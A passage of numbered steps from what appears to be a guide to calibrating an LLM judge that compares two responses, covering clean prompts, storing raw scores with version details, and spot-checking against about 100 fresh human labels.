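3. **Record it before anything else.** The prompt should contain only the question, the two responses and the criteria. Leave out earlier scores, other judges' verdicts and users' opinions, and take the reading before the judge writes any reasoning. If the judge reasons later, save that verdict separately.
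4. **Keep the raw number.** Store it with the versions of the judge, the prompt and the policy that wrote the responses. Corrections can then be refitted without asking the judge again.
5. **Check it against recent labels.** Label about 100 randomly chosen pairs from the current work, including confident verdicts, and record the date. This gives only a rough check, since 10 errors in 100 verdicts are compatible with a true error rate of about 5% to 18%. Repeat it whenever the judge, the prompt or the kind of question changes, and at intervals while a policy is training against the judge.
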